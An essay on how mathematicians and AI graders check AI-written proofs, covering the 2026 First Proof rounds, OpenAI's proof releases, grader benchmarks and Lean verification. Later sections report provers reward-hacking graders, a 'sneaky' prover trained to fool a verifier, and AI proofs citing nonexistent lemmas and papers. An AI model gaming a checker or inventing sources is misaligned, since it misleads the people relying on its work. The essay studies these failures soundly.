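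More readers would help. Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2020), in *The role of testimony in mathematics*, note that many mathematicians want several experts to check a proof before they rely on it without checking it themselves. They argue that each further expert adds confidence because different people check a proof in different ways. In the last row, if a second reader with the same error rates independently checked the proofs the first had passed, 53% of the proofs passed by both would be correct. A third such reader would raise this to 78%. The gain is smaller if the readers tend to miss the same mistakes, as Kempe's readers did for eleven years.

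The time this takes may be an even bigger problem. At ten hours per proof, the reader spends 10,000 hours in each row, or about 12 hours for each correct proof she passes in the first row and 105 in the last.

AI-written proofs belong in different rows, depending on who releases them. A laboratory that releases only proofs that have passed its own checks may be near the top, and someone who submits whatever a chatbot produces may be near the bottom. Reviews of AI-written proofs give some idea of the actual rates.

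### How to ration attention

Journals were short of referees before AI systems could write research-level proofs. Greiffenhagen's interviewees complained of too many papers and too few referees, though most didn't yet call it a crisis. In a companion article, Greiffenhagen (2023) reports that top journals responded to rising submissions by first asking senior experts for a "quick opinion" on a paper's importance, and sending it to a referee for checking only if the opinion was favorable. This saves a lot of work, but a journal can reject a correct proof that no one has checked.

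In October 2026 arXiv, the website where many mathematicians post papers before refereeing, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions in all fields had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and rose to 42,152 in October. Because the limit treats everyone alike, it avoids judging anyone's reputation, but it also does little to raise the share of papers that are correct, except by making prolific submitters choose their best work. It also holds back a careful author who has three good papers in a month.

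Many publishers require authors to disclose how they used AI. This can help a referee decide how closely to read, if the disclosure is honest and specific. "AI assisted with this paper" could mean that a system corrected the grammar or that it found the whole proof. Authors could more usefully state which arguments came from an AI system, who has checked them line by line, and who will answer questions about them. But if referees treat any mention of AI as a reason to reject a paper, authors will have an incentive to leave it out.

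It seems defensible for referees to consider where a proof came from when deciding what to read first and how closely to read it. As the table shows, the probability that a proof is correct can depend heavily on its source, and a referee with ten hours to spare has to take that into account. But it isn't defensible to call a particular proof wrong because its producer has a poor record, or to excuse a gap because the producer has a good one.

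The label "AI" is also too broad to be much use, since it covers both ends of the table. A referee would do better to ask how well the particular system and the person submitting its work have done on similar problems. Newcomers have no record, so they need another way to earn attention, such as supplying a formal proof or isolating a short key step that an expert can check in an hour.

Even when rationing by reputation works well on average, correct papers by unknown authors wait longer and mistakes by famous ones get through more easily. In 2022 the American Mathematical Society began hiding authors' names from referees at two of its journals, mainly to reduce bias. This protects newcomers but removes information that referees use to save time. A journal could instead let referees see the names and send a few randomly chosen papers by trusted authors for a full check, which would also show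 how often its trust was misplaced.

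## What has human review of AI-written proofs found?

During 2026 mathematicians began to find out what share of AI-written proofs are correct. They graded AI answers to questions they had already solved and read AI-written proofs of unsolved problems. The readings were quite thorough at first, but by October proofs were arriving in the hundreds and most had to wait to be read.

### First Proof: ten questions with hidden answers

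On February 5, 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that they had a proof of about five pages or less for each question but had never posted it, so an AI system couldn't look it up. They put encrypted answers online and released the unencrypted answers on February 13.

The organizers first tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the systems produced confident proofs for all ten, but only the ninth and tenth were correct. The tenth answer was better than the human one because it needed less computation. Tamara Kolda, who had set the question, traced the answer's main idea to an earlier paper that the AI system hadn't cited.

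Each question's author then explained what was wrong with the best attempts. Some relied on a false statement. In the seventh question, a lemma implied that a certain number calculated from a map must be zero if the map moves every point. Shmuel Weinberger refuted this with a shift of the number line, which moves every point but gives −1. He also pointed to known examples showing that no proof based on the same few facts could work, so repairing the lemma would not help.

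Mohammed Abouzaid knew that the proofs for the eighth question had a gap before he found it, because they put the surroundings of every corner and edge of a surface into a standard position without any discussion of whether these choices fit together. He then read one proof carefully and found the faulty step. It assumed that the regions around the edges need not overlap the regions around the corners, but they must overlap because every edge ends at a corner.

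Other answers solved an easier problem. The second question required a single function that works for every member of a family, but some attempts used a different function for each member. A few runs on the fifth question cited lemmas that didn't exist, and one cited a nonexistent paper.

The organizers didn't grade what other people submitted, so those verdicts are less certain. OpenAI posted ten attempts on February 14, and its chief scientist thought that six were probably correct. Mathematicians pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six almost immediately, and by February 20 the company had lowered its count to "at least five". In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its proof for the second question, which it had at first believed, was wrong. Its staff had suggested strategies to retry and had sometimes picked the best of several attempts, so the result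 doesn't show how often a first attempt is right. Counting all entrants, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that AI systems had solved more than half of the questions, with varying amounts of human help.

Google's system Aletheia produced two answers to the seventh question. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classifies one as valid and the other as invalid, with a fatal and very well hidden error. A reader who had checked the valid answer and then trusted the system would have accepted the invalid one too. *RMA* (2026) mentions that Aletheia had no released solution for four of the ten questions. This is encouraging, because a system that withholds its failures gives readers fewer wrong proofs to check.

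### Thirty referees in June

The second round was much stricter. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were academic programs that call public models many times. Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions between June 4 and 8, including two days together at Harvard. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it.

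A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organizers told referees to count a correction to a mathematical gap as minor only if they were so sure a knowledgeable mathematician could fix the gap that they wouldn't need to see the correction.

Tao cites the result that at least one system produced a passing proof for seven of the ten problems. That figure takes the best of four attempts, so a single proof is less likely to pass. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the academic program of that name produced passing proofs for six problems, at about $350 each. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with one query per problem at about $12, did so for four of the nine problems that the ProofCouncil team analyzed. These samples are small, but they put such systems closer to the 50% row of the earlier table than to the 90% row.

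The proofs tended to fail at the hardest step. Referees repeatedly found that the AI systems wrote out routine steps in great detail, then covered the difficult one with "standard arguments" or a citation. One submission on the fourth problem deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem that does not appear in the paper it cited, an earlier one by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. Two submissions on the third problem relied on lemmas that the cited sources don't seem to contain, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of these lemmas.

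Some errors were easy to find. Another submission on the fourth problem stated, on its first page, two inequalities about four-dimensional boxes. Enlarging both boxes by a factor c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so the inequalities can't hold at every size.

Correct solutions also had faults in citation and presentation. The three systems that solved the second problem all followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz. One adapted parts of it line by line, including the labels on the points, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected that submission for plagiarism, but the organizers had told referees not to fail correct mathematics over its citations. None of the solutions included a figure, although the referees considered figures necessary for checking constructions in this subject.

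### The unit distance problem

On May 20, a few weeks before the June grading, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A square grid gives many unit distances because its distances repeat. Away from the edges, each point has 12 others at distance 5, since 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². It has 16 at distance √65, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 turns these into unit distances. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs per point, but the gain grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for every c > 0, the number of unit distances stays below n¹⁺ᶜ once n is large enough. The model's construction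 gives more than n¹⁺ᶜ unit distances for some fixed c > 0 and arbitrarily large n.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete, "digested" version of the proof in a few pages, followed by individual comments from its nine authors.

The grid's points can be written as a + bi, with a and b whole numbers. The new construction replaces these with larger systems of algebraic numbers, whose size depends on a number f. As f grows, the number of points and the number of moves of length 1 available from each point both grow exponentially. The number of moves from each point is therefore a fixed power of the number of points, which the grid never achieves.

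The steps come from factoring. In a suitable system, an ordinary prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors. Choosing one of k + 1 options for each pair gives (k + 1)ᶠ combinations. These fall into h classes, so some class contains at least (k + 1)ᶠ/h of them, and comparing its members gives at least that many steps. Since h also grows exponentially with f, k must be large enough that (k + 1)ᶠ grows faster than h.

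OpenAI's model took k = 1, which gives only two options at each pair, and made up for this by using many primes at once. A reader then had to check that number systems exist in which all those primes split, without h growing too fast. After reading the proof, Will Sawin saw that a single prime is enough if k is large. The systems needed for one prime exist by well-known theorems, so a reader has almost nothing left to check in that part. The nine authors also built the systems in stages of degree two instead of three, which is easier to write down, and connected the argument to closely related earlier papers. Melanie Matchett Wood complained that the AI-written paper hadn't cited those papers properly.

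Understanding the proof better also made the result easier to improve. The short version gives an explicit exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is too close to 1 for anyone to confirm the theorem by plotting points and counting. Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Sawin had a construction with exponent 1.014114 within a week. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days.

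The checking seems to have been quick, though nobody has published the total time it took. Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt to look at the proof because he knew the theory of the number systems it used, and he writes that it didn't take him long to be convinced. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe the human verification as taking place within a day, but that leaves out earlier reading. Litt apparently saw the proof several days before the announcement, since he mentions spending the weekend after he read it on variants.

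The nine people named on the digested version didn't all check the proof independently. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. He would still have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, presumably because of what his coauthors told him. Wood cautions about drawing conclusions from a success, since the announcement doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

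### "Ten Advances" and its audit

On August 1, OpenAI published *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, with a Lean proof of each main result. The manuscript is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. OpenAI's files listed the formal work as "agent-reviewed", so there was no digested proof like the one in May. People outside the company had to organize the human reading.

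For *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) collected the 18 reports that reviewers of the ten proofs had written by August 27 and examined what the reviewers had checked in each. They didn't reconstruct the proofs themselves. Each chapter had between one and three reports. Some reviewers contributed calculations, while others mostly commented on structure. The 18 reports don't represent 18 independent reviewers.

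The audit sorts complaints into four kinds. A confirmed error is a statement or inference that someone has shown to be wrong. An unresolved gap is a necessary step without enough justification. An expository omission is a missing calculation that a reader can recover, such as an optimization in Chapter 10 that the manuscript calls "direct". Incomplete verification means that the reviewer didn't check deeply enough to say whether the argument holds. Ordinary referee reports often don't distinguish incomplete verification from approval.

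The most dramatic objection was the reviewers' mistake. Chapter 6 concerns games that players with quantum devices play many times at once, and an early report claimed that one lemma had a condition backward. The manuscript's condition was about the probability of failure, written with a bar over the letter W. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about the probability of success. The reviewer's objection to the altered formula was reasonable, and that formula even had a counterexample. The reviewer was evidently working from the extracted text, since the bar is visible on the typeset page.

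The most serious remaining doubt concerns Chapter 8, which proves an inequality about the volumes of convex bodies. One of its two reports recommends minor revision, while the other recommends major revision because several passages of analysis are too compressed for anyone to check fully. Neither found an error. Later work on when the two sides of the inequality are equal doesn't resolve this doubt, since that is a different theorem.

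For some chapters, later work is better evidence than the reports. Chapter 7 shows that, in n dimensions, it is hard to find a lattice point whose distance from a given point is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the minimum. Another researcher, Z. Song, has since proved hardness for factors close to n^(1/8). Any method that achieves the smaller factor also achieves the larger one, so if Song's proof is right and uses matching definitions, OpenAI's conclusion holds even if its own proof has a flaw. Two teams have also reused the construction in Chapter 3 to obtain new examples. By contrast, Chapter 4 has only one report, and critics have disputed its disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture.

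Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that no confirmed substantive error remains in a main result, and that human reconstruction of the proofs is incomplete. Both conclusions seem right, but the first is weaker evidence of correctness than it sounds, because a report that checks one constant in Chapter 1 would miss a mistake in the estimates around it. They also organized the project, wrote some of its reports, including the Chapter 6 audit, and used AI to help write the article. They disclose this and have made the underlying reports public, so readers can check their summary.

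### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed on or how many wrong proofs it produced.

Sources count the formal proofs differently. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports code for 127 of the 372 solved problems, or about a third. They may be counting different things, or the counts may be from different days, because OpenAI has said it will keep adding formal proofs. On either count, most of the results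 depended on human readers when they came out.

On October 7, a day after release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because someone had found a sign error in a proof, leaving 719. It revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) points out that the three withdrawn papers were among those without Lean proofs. He also argues that the company's checking must be good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and have found few.

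This is a fair point about the most famous results, which surely attracted the most readers. For the rest, its strength depends on how many manuscripts people have read. If one manuscript in 20 has a fatal error, experts would expect to find about one flawed manuscript by carefully reading 20, and about 36 by reading all 722. So finding very few errors is reassuring only if experts have read many of the manuscripts, and nobody appears to have published a count of how many an expert has read in full.

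Unclear writing is probably slowing the count. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опублікувала 722 математичні роботи, але вчені вже знайшли в них помилки* (2026) relays an account by Melissa Lee, whose senior colleague looked up the solution to a problem that had long interested him. He found the paper so hard to follow that he would have rejected it immediately as a referee. The proof may still be correct, but he gave up on it, and checking it requires readers like him.

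ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI on the release called publication the start of a process. The company plans to pay for workshops and conferences on the major results. Other specialists would now have to do for hundreds of proofs what Sawin and his coauthors did for one in May.

### Why some reviews were fast

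Length is the most obvious reason. Victor Wang, another of the nine authors, thinks checking the unit distance proof went smoothly because it is only a few pages long, and that people would have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. First Proof capped the AI systems' answers at 12 pages, while many of the October papers run to more than 100.

A proof is also easier to check when the reviewer knows its tools. Litt could judge the unit distance proof quickly because its hardest ingredient was a theory he already knew, and only the way of using it was new. The disputed passages in Chapter 8 also use established methods, but they are hard to check because the manuscript compresses them so much that a specialist has to redo the work.

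The First Proof referees also had an advantage because somebody already knew the answers. One submission in June was an attempted proof that a certain structure doesn't exist, but the problem's authors had already constructed one. A referee for an open problem has no known solution to compare with, so she would probably need longer than the five days in June.

The supply of readers also limits human review. If every remaining October manuscript got two reports, as in June, and each report took the eight to ten hours that Greiffenhagen found typical, the total would be between 11,500 and 14,400 hours. That is six or seven years of full-time work for one person, and the long papers would add more. A whole discipline could do that much work, but each paper needs a few particular people. The First Proof organizers sent several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each of ten problems.

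Human review also depends on qualified people being willing to do it. In May, OpenAI approached suitable experts before announcing anything, and they found the problem exciting enough to spend a weekend on. After the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics urged researchers to stop collaborating with the company, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. A boycott would make it harder for OpenAI to recruit specialists before an announcement, as it did with Litt, though anyone could still read the papers independently.

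## Can AI systems check informal proofs?

An AI system can go through a paper in one to five hours, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), and a laboratory can run hundreds of copies at once. These systems would end the shortage of readers if mathematicians could rely on their verdicts.

### How an AI grader works

The simplest AI grader is a language model with written instructions. *RefGrader* (2025) gives an example in which the model is told to check a solution step by step, including whether each statement is true, whether each step follows and whether the argument covers every case. For a contest problem, the instructions can include a reference solution and a rubric, which lists the points for each part. An open problem has neither, so the grader has to work out what a proof would need.

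Models often give different verdicts on the same proof from one run to the next, so many grading systems run the model several times and take a vote. A stricter rule accepts a proof only if every run accepts it. If a model catches a certain mistake in half of its runs, the chance that eight independent runs all miss it is 1 in 256. But if each run also has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct proof, the strict rule with eight runs would reject about a third of correct proofs.

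A second model can filter out false alarms. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that does this. One agent splits the proof in two, splits the halves again, and looks for errors in the whole and in each part. Another agent takes each suspected error separately and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects the proof if it confirms even one such error. The designers expected that checking a specific criticism would be easier than finding one, much as checking a proof is easier than finding it.

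In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as short blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each block separately. In one AI-written olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set never contains both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow, as the set {1, −2} shows. The lemma's block put the early result next to the stronger claim, and the checker caught the mistake.

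### Two ways to be wrong

A grader makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong proof and a false rejection when it fails a correct one. False acceptance matters more to someone deciding whether to believe a theorem. An author can answer a mistaken objection, but a wrong proof that has passed may never be checked again, and other people may build on it.

Nie and colleagues nevertheless limit false rejections first, usually to 5%, and then try to reject as many wrong proofs as possible. This suits their purpose because an expert still reads every proof that passes, and correct solutions to hard problems are too rare to throw away.

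### The first graders and trained verifiers

Early AI graders were far too generous. *Proof or Bluff?*, published in March 2025, tested leading models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad problems. Expert judges gave nearly all the models less than 5% of the points, while AI graders gave the same answers much higher marks. Later that year, the Open Proof Corpus provided thousands of AI-written proofs with human verdicts for testing and training graders. Even models that wrote good proofs could be poor graders. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was right only half the time when it graded olympiad proofs.

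To build DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored, and used another model to check that the faults the verifier reported were real. It then rewarded a prover for writing proofs that the verifier scored highly. As the prover improved, its proofs became harder to judge, and DeepSeek used some of them to train the verifier further. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeekMath-V2 also reached gold-medal level, at an estimated cost of up to $3,000 per problem. The system graded each answer 64 times.

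### What graders caught and missed in 2026

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 AI-written proofs that experts had already judged. The problems came mostly from university courses, textbooks and doctoral exams.

| Model | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 79% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 51% |
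| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% |

The test was harder than ordinary grading because the team had removed proofs that were easy to classify, and stronger models have come out since. Even so, the false acceptance rates are high. If only 10% of the proofs given to GPT-5.5 were correct, about three quarters of those it accepted would be wrong. GPT-5.5 also rejected some wrong proofs for bad reasons. When Kong and colleagues counted only rejections whose explanation matched the experts', the share of wrong proofs it caught fell from 73% to 55%.

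Partial credit is also difficult for AI graders. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, put errors into solutions to olympiad problems and had models grade them from 0 to 7. Agreement between two human experts was 0.76, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). No model reached 0.70 agreement with the experts, even when given a reference solution and a rubric. Without the solution and rubric, the best score was 0.53. Taking the majority of 16 votes helped only a little. Some small models did worse with the reference solution because they couldn't follow it.

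*K2-Horizon* (2026) builds a benchmark, MathErrataBench, from authors' own corrections to their papers, partly because errors that researchers insert may differ from those that mathematicians make. Barkallah and colleagues had already built a similar benchmark from 100 papers with 109 known errors. Their checker, running a small model eight times on each paper, missed about 40% of the errors. It also reported several other possible errors per paper that the authors hadn't mentioned, some of which may be real. With a stronger model, a single run found 66% of the errors that referees had reported in 16 of the June First Proof solutions, and 77% of its reports matched one of those errors. A grader that read the same proofs without dividing them into blocks found 54% of them.

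Very strict checkers accept fewer wrong proofs, but they also reject some correct ones. The checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* caught all ten wrong proofs in a set of 21 but rejected three of the 11 correct ones. One of the three divided by numbers that the problem's wording allowed to be zero, though experts would assume they weren't. Ten wrong proofs are too few to show that the checker rarely accepts them. *LeanSide* (2026), which uses Lean to check prose proofs, accepted very few wrong or incomplete proofs but reported an error in 11 of 56 correct ones.

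These error rates also affect how good AI provers appear. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) reports that GPT 5.6 Pro proved 204 of 300 results in theoretical computer science, or 68%, according to an AI verifier. The team used 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs to help design the verifier's instructions. If such a verifier accepted every correct proof and 20% of incorrect ones, a prover that was right 60% of the time would also score 68%.

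### The Ramanujan Challenge

In July and August 2026, a group at the Technion in Israel ran the Ramanujan Challenge, which asked for proofs of ten formulas, most of them for constants such as π. The group had unpublished proofs of eight, and the other two were open conjectures. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) report in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* that the challenge received 228 submissions, totalling 4,802 pages of prose and more than a million lines of code.

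The first formula is a continued fraction:

aₙ = −220n³ − 484n² − 301n − 42

bₙ = 4n²(2n + 1)²(5n − 4)(5n + 6)

a₀ + b₁/(a₁ + b₂/(a₂ + b₃/(a₃ + …))) = 6/(3 − π)

The left side is −42.3782 if the calculation stops at a₁, −42.37505 if it stops at a₂ and −42.3750800 if it stops at a₃. The right side is −42.3750798.

Sorani and colleagues place evidence on a "trust spectrum", with numerical agreement like this at the bottom, computer algebra in the middle and a Lean proof at the top. Numerical agreement ranks lowest because two different numbers can share as many digits as anyone has calculated. Computer algebra, which manipulates formulas exactly, can confirm an identity for every n at once, but it doesn't necessarily track every assumption. For example, many systems simplify x/x to 1 without adding the condition that x can't be 0.

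The team's pipeline for grading submissions has four steps:

1. A script runs the Python code and builds the Lean code. It records what fails and lists any `sorry` or added axiom in the Lean files.
2. One agent summarizes the prose proof and lists its problems, without seeing the code. Another does the same for the code, without seeing the prose.
3. A third agent compares the two reports and looks for conflicts, such as a proof that needs an exact identity and code that only tests it numerically.
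4. A person or a model grades the prose and the code separately as correct, partial or having major issues.

The first two agents work separately so that a confident claim in the prose can't influence the review of the code. The code reviewer's instructions also include a warning that a program may run perfectly and still verify something weaker than the author claims.

Human reviewers judged 54 of the 137 prose proofs for the eight main questions to be correct. The team then had Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna grade the same proofs with and without the pipeline. The table combines the three models' results. Its second row shows the team's figures recalculated as a share of the proofs that the reviewers judged partial or worse.

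| | Prose, model alone | Prose, with pipeline | Code, model alone | Code, with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same grade as the human reviewer | 66% | 63% | 54% | 63% |
| Flawed work graded correct | 12% | 8% | 30% | 15% |

The pipeline clearly improved grading for code, though from a low base. A grader that always answered "partial" would also have agreed with the reviewers 54% of the time. For prose, the pipeline mostly made the models stricter. They accepted fewer flawed proofs but marked down 36% of correct ones, up from 28%. When a model graded a prose proof as correct, it was right about 80% of the time on its own and 84% with the pipeline.

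The human verdicts are an imperfect standard because only one person judged each part of a submission, and the reviewers of the prose and the non-Lean code had read AI summaries and used an AI assistant. Some of the improved agreement on code could therefore come from people and models reading similar reports.

The kind of code submitted helped predict whether the prose proof was correct. Among submissions whose code only made numerical checks, 6% had a correct prose proof, compared with 52% where the code used computer algebra. Where a Lean file contained unproved placeholders or added axioms, 11% of the accompanying prose proofs were correct, compared with 49% where it contained neither. Anyone with hundreds of submissions to read could use these differences to decide where to start.

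### Shared blind spots

Having more graders vote on a proof helps only if they sometimes notice the error. A model that accepts a false lemma when writing a proof will probably accept it again when grading, and models from different companies may share errors because they learned from much of the same mathematics. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had a fresh agent review each result their agents produced. A fresh agent doesn't see the reasoning that misled the first one, but it may still make the same mistake.

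Liu describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of review by Claude and GPT models found nothing wrong with an early draft. The OSVerify checking procedure then found an error, using an older GPT model than some of those reviews had used. The twelve clean reports were therefore much weaker evidence than twelve independent opinions would have been. The better procedure's success is encouraging, but Liu helped to build OSVerify and to write the proof, and a single success doesn't show how often OSVerify fails.

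### Provers that learn to persuade

A grader's blind spots matter more when the producer can keep revising until the proof passes. Dang and colleagues discuss an earlier system in which a model wrote an olympiad proof, a grader criticized it, and the model tried again. On 28 of 30 problems, the grader eventually gave a solution full marks five times in a row. A separate grader, which had a human solution for comparison, judged most of those solutions completely wrong. Dang and colleagues call this a "cognitive well", trace it to a loophole in the first grader's instructions, and compare it to reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing the intended task.

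That model only had to keep changing whatever the grader flagged, which can hide an error without correcting it. Nobody had trained it to deceive the grader. Training a prover against a fixed verifier, as in the first stage of DeepSeek's method, rewards the same kind of change on a larger scale. Improving the verifier along with the prover reduces the problem, but only for errors that somebody has found and labeled.

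Dang and colleagues take doubtful claims out of the proof and give each one, along with its negation, to a fresh copy of the model as a new problem. If the copy proves the negation, the original argument fails, however convincing it looked. They also limit the grader's feedback to a short list of mistakes, which gives the writer less information.

Another approach is to train the prover to write proofs that are easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model is rewarded for convincing a weaker one. An OpenAI team tried this in 2024 with school-level word problems. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that a small verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" one for wrong solutions that it accepted. As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky one's less accurately. The helpful prover solved fewer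 problems than a model trained only to get the right answer.

Barkallah and colleagues suggest training provers to write directly in their block format, so that nobody has to translate a finished proof. This would at least force a producer to state what each step assumes. But a reader of a clear, well-organized proof still doesn't know whether its prover was trained more like the helpful prover or the sneaky one.

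### What an AI check is worth

AI graders are already useful for finding errors. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints and found a mathematical mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed, though the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case Liu describes, OSVerify found a major error in an AI-assisted proof. A GPT model repaired it, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof again.

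AI checkers can also reduce how much experts have to read. On proofs from First Proof, with a deliberately weak model and a 5% limit on false rejections, OSVerify rejected 58% of the wrong proofs, compared with 36% for simple voting. If 10% of submissions are correct, an expert who reads everything reads ten proofs for each correct one. She would read about seven if voting filtered the submissions first, and about five with OSVerify. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the cutoffs on the same proofs they used for the test. AI review can similarly help find formal statements that don't match the intended theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that it catches most of these errors but raises many false alarms.

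An AI grader's report is more useful when it identifies an error than when it finds none. If the grader points to a false lemma and gives a counterexample, a mathematician can check the counterexample herself, however reliable the grader is. If the grader finds no errors, she has to rely on its record with similar proofs, and judging by the published results, that record isn't good enough to certify a theorem.

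A grader's finding of no errors is even weaker evidence if the producer obtained it. The producer can revise a proof until the grader accepts it, or submit only the attempts that pass, much as someone can search for bases for which 561 passes a primality test. The reader would learn more by choosing a grader herself, preferably one that the producer hasn't had a chance to test proofs against.

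## How is a formal proof checked when its producer is not trusted?

Unlike an AI grader, a proof assistant's kernel gives the same answer every time, however fluent or famous the producer is. But the producer also writes the file that the kernel reads, and can write it in several ways that make Lean report no errors without proving the theorem. By 2026 Lean users had worked out a routine that closes these loopholes. In November they applied it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis far too long for anyone to read.

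### Statements as types, proofs as terms

In most programming languages, every expression has a type. The expression 2 + 5 has the type "number", and a function that expects text won't accept it. Lean applies the same idea to mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term, or expression, of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

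Take the claim that 4 is even, with the earlier definition by which n is even if n = 2 * k for some natural number k:

```
theorem four_even : IsEven 4 := ⟨2, rfl⟩
```

The statement is `IsEven 4`, and the term is the pair after the `:=`. It consists of the number 2 and `rfl`, a built-in proof that anything equals itself. The kernel checks it in three steps:

1. It replaces `IsEven 4` with its definition, ∃ k, 4 = 2 * k.
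2. A term of this type has to be a natural number together with a proof that the equation holds for that number. The term offers 2, so the second part has to prove 4 = 2 * 2.
3. It calculates 2 * 2 and gets 4. The equation is now 4 = 4, which `rfl` proves, so the kernel accepts the term.

If the producer had written 3 instead of 2, the kernel would have calculated 2 * 3 = 6 and rejected the term because 6 does not equal 4.

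A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The earlier theorem `even_add_even`, for example, takes a proof that m is even and a proof that n is even, and returns a proof that m + n is even. The term `even_add_even four_even four_even` therefore proves that 4 + 4 is even. The kernel only has to confirm that both arguments have the type the function expects. It doesn't recheck the proof of `even_add_even`, and it would reject a proof that 7 is prime in either position. Proofs of famous conjectures are built the same way, from many more functions.

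### The de Bruijn criterion

Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside Lean's kernel, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search". The idea is much older than Lean and is known as the de Bruijn criterion, after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who designed Automath. A proof assistant meets the criterion if a small, separate program can recheck every proof it produces. How the proof was found then doesn't matter, because the proof term contains everything the checker needs. The checker should be small because someone has to trust it, and one person can read a small program or even write a new one.

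In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), the computer scientist Randy Pollack imagined someone announcing a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem, and asked what reason this would give anyone else to believe the theorem. The proof would be too long to read usefully. Pollack separated two questions. A program, preferably a simple one that the reader has chosen, can decide whether the file is a valid derivation in its formal system. The reader has to decide what the derivation proves, by reading the final statement and the definitions it uses.

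This greatly reduces what a person has to read, since a theorem whose proof runs to millions of lines may have a one-line statement. Pollack conceded that the result still isn't quite like reading a proof in a journal, because it depends on facts about the physical world, such as whether the computer works properly.

### Why a file that compiles may prove nothing

The Lean reference manual calls code "malicious" if it goes out of its way to trick the user or exploit bugs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. This caution is reasonable because a bug in Lean may be easier to find than a proof, and an AI system can reward-hack Lean without intending any deception, just as it can reward-hack an AI grader.

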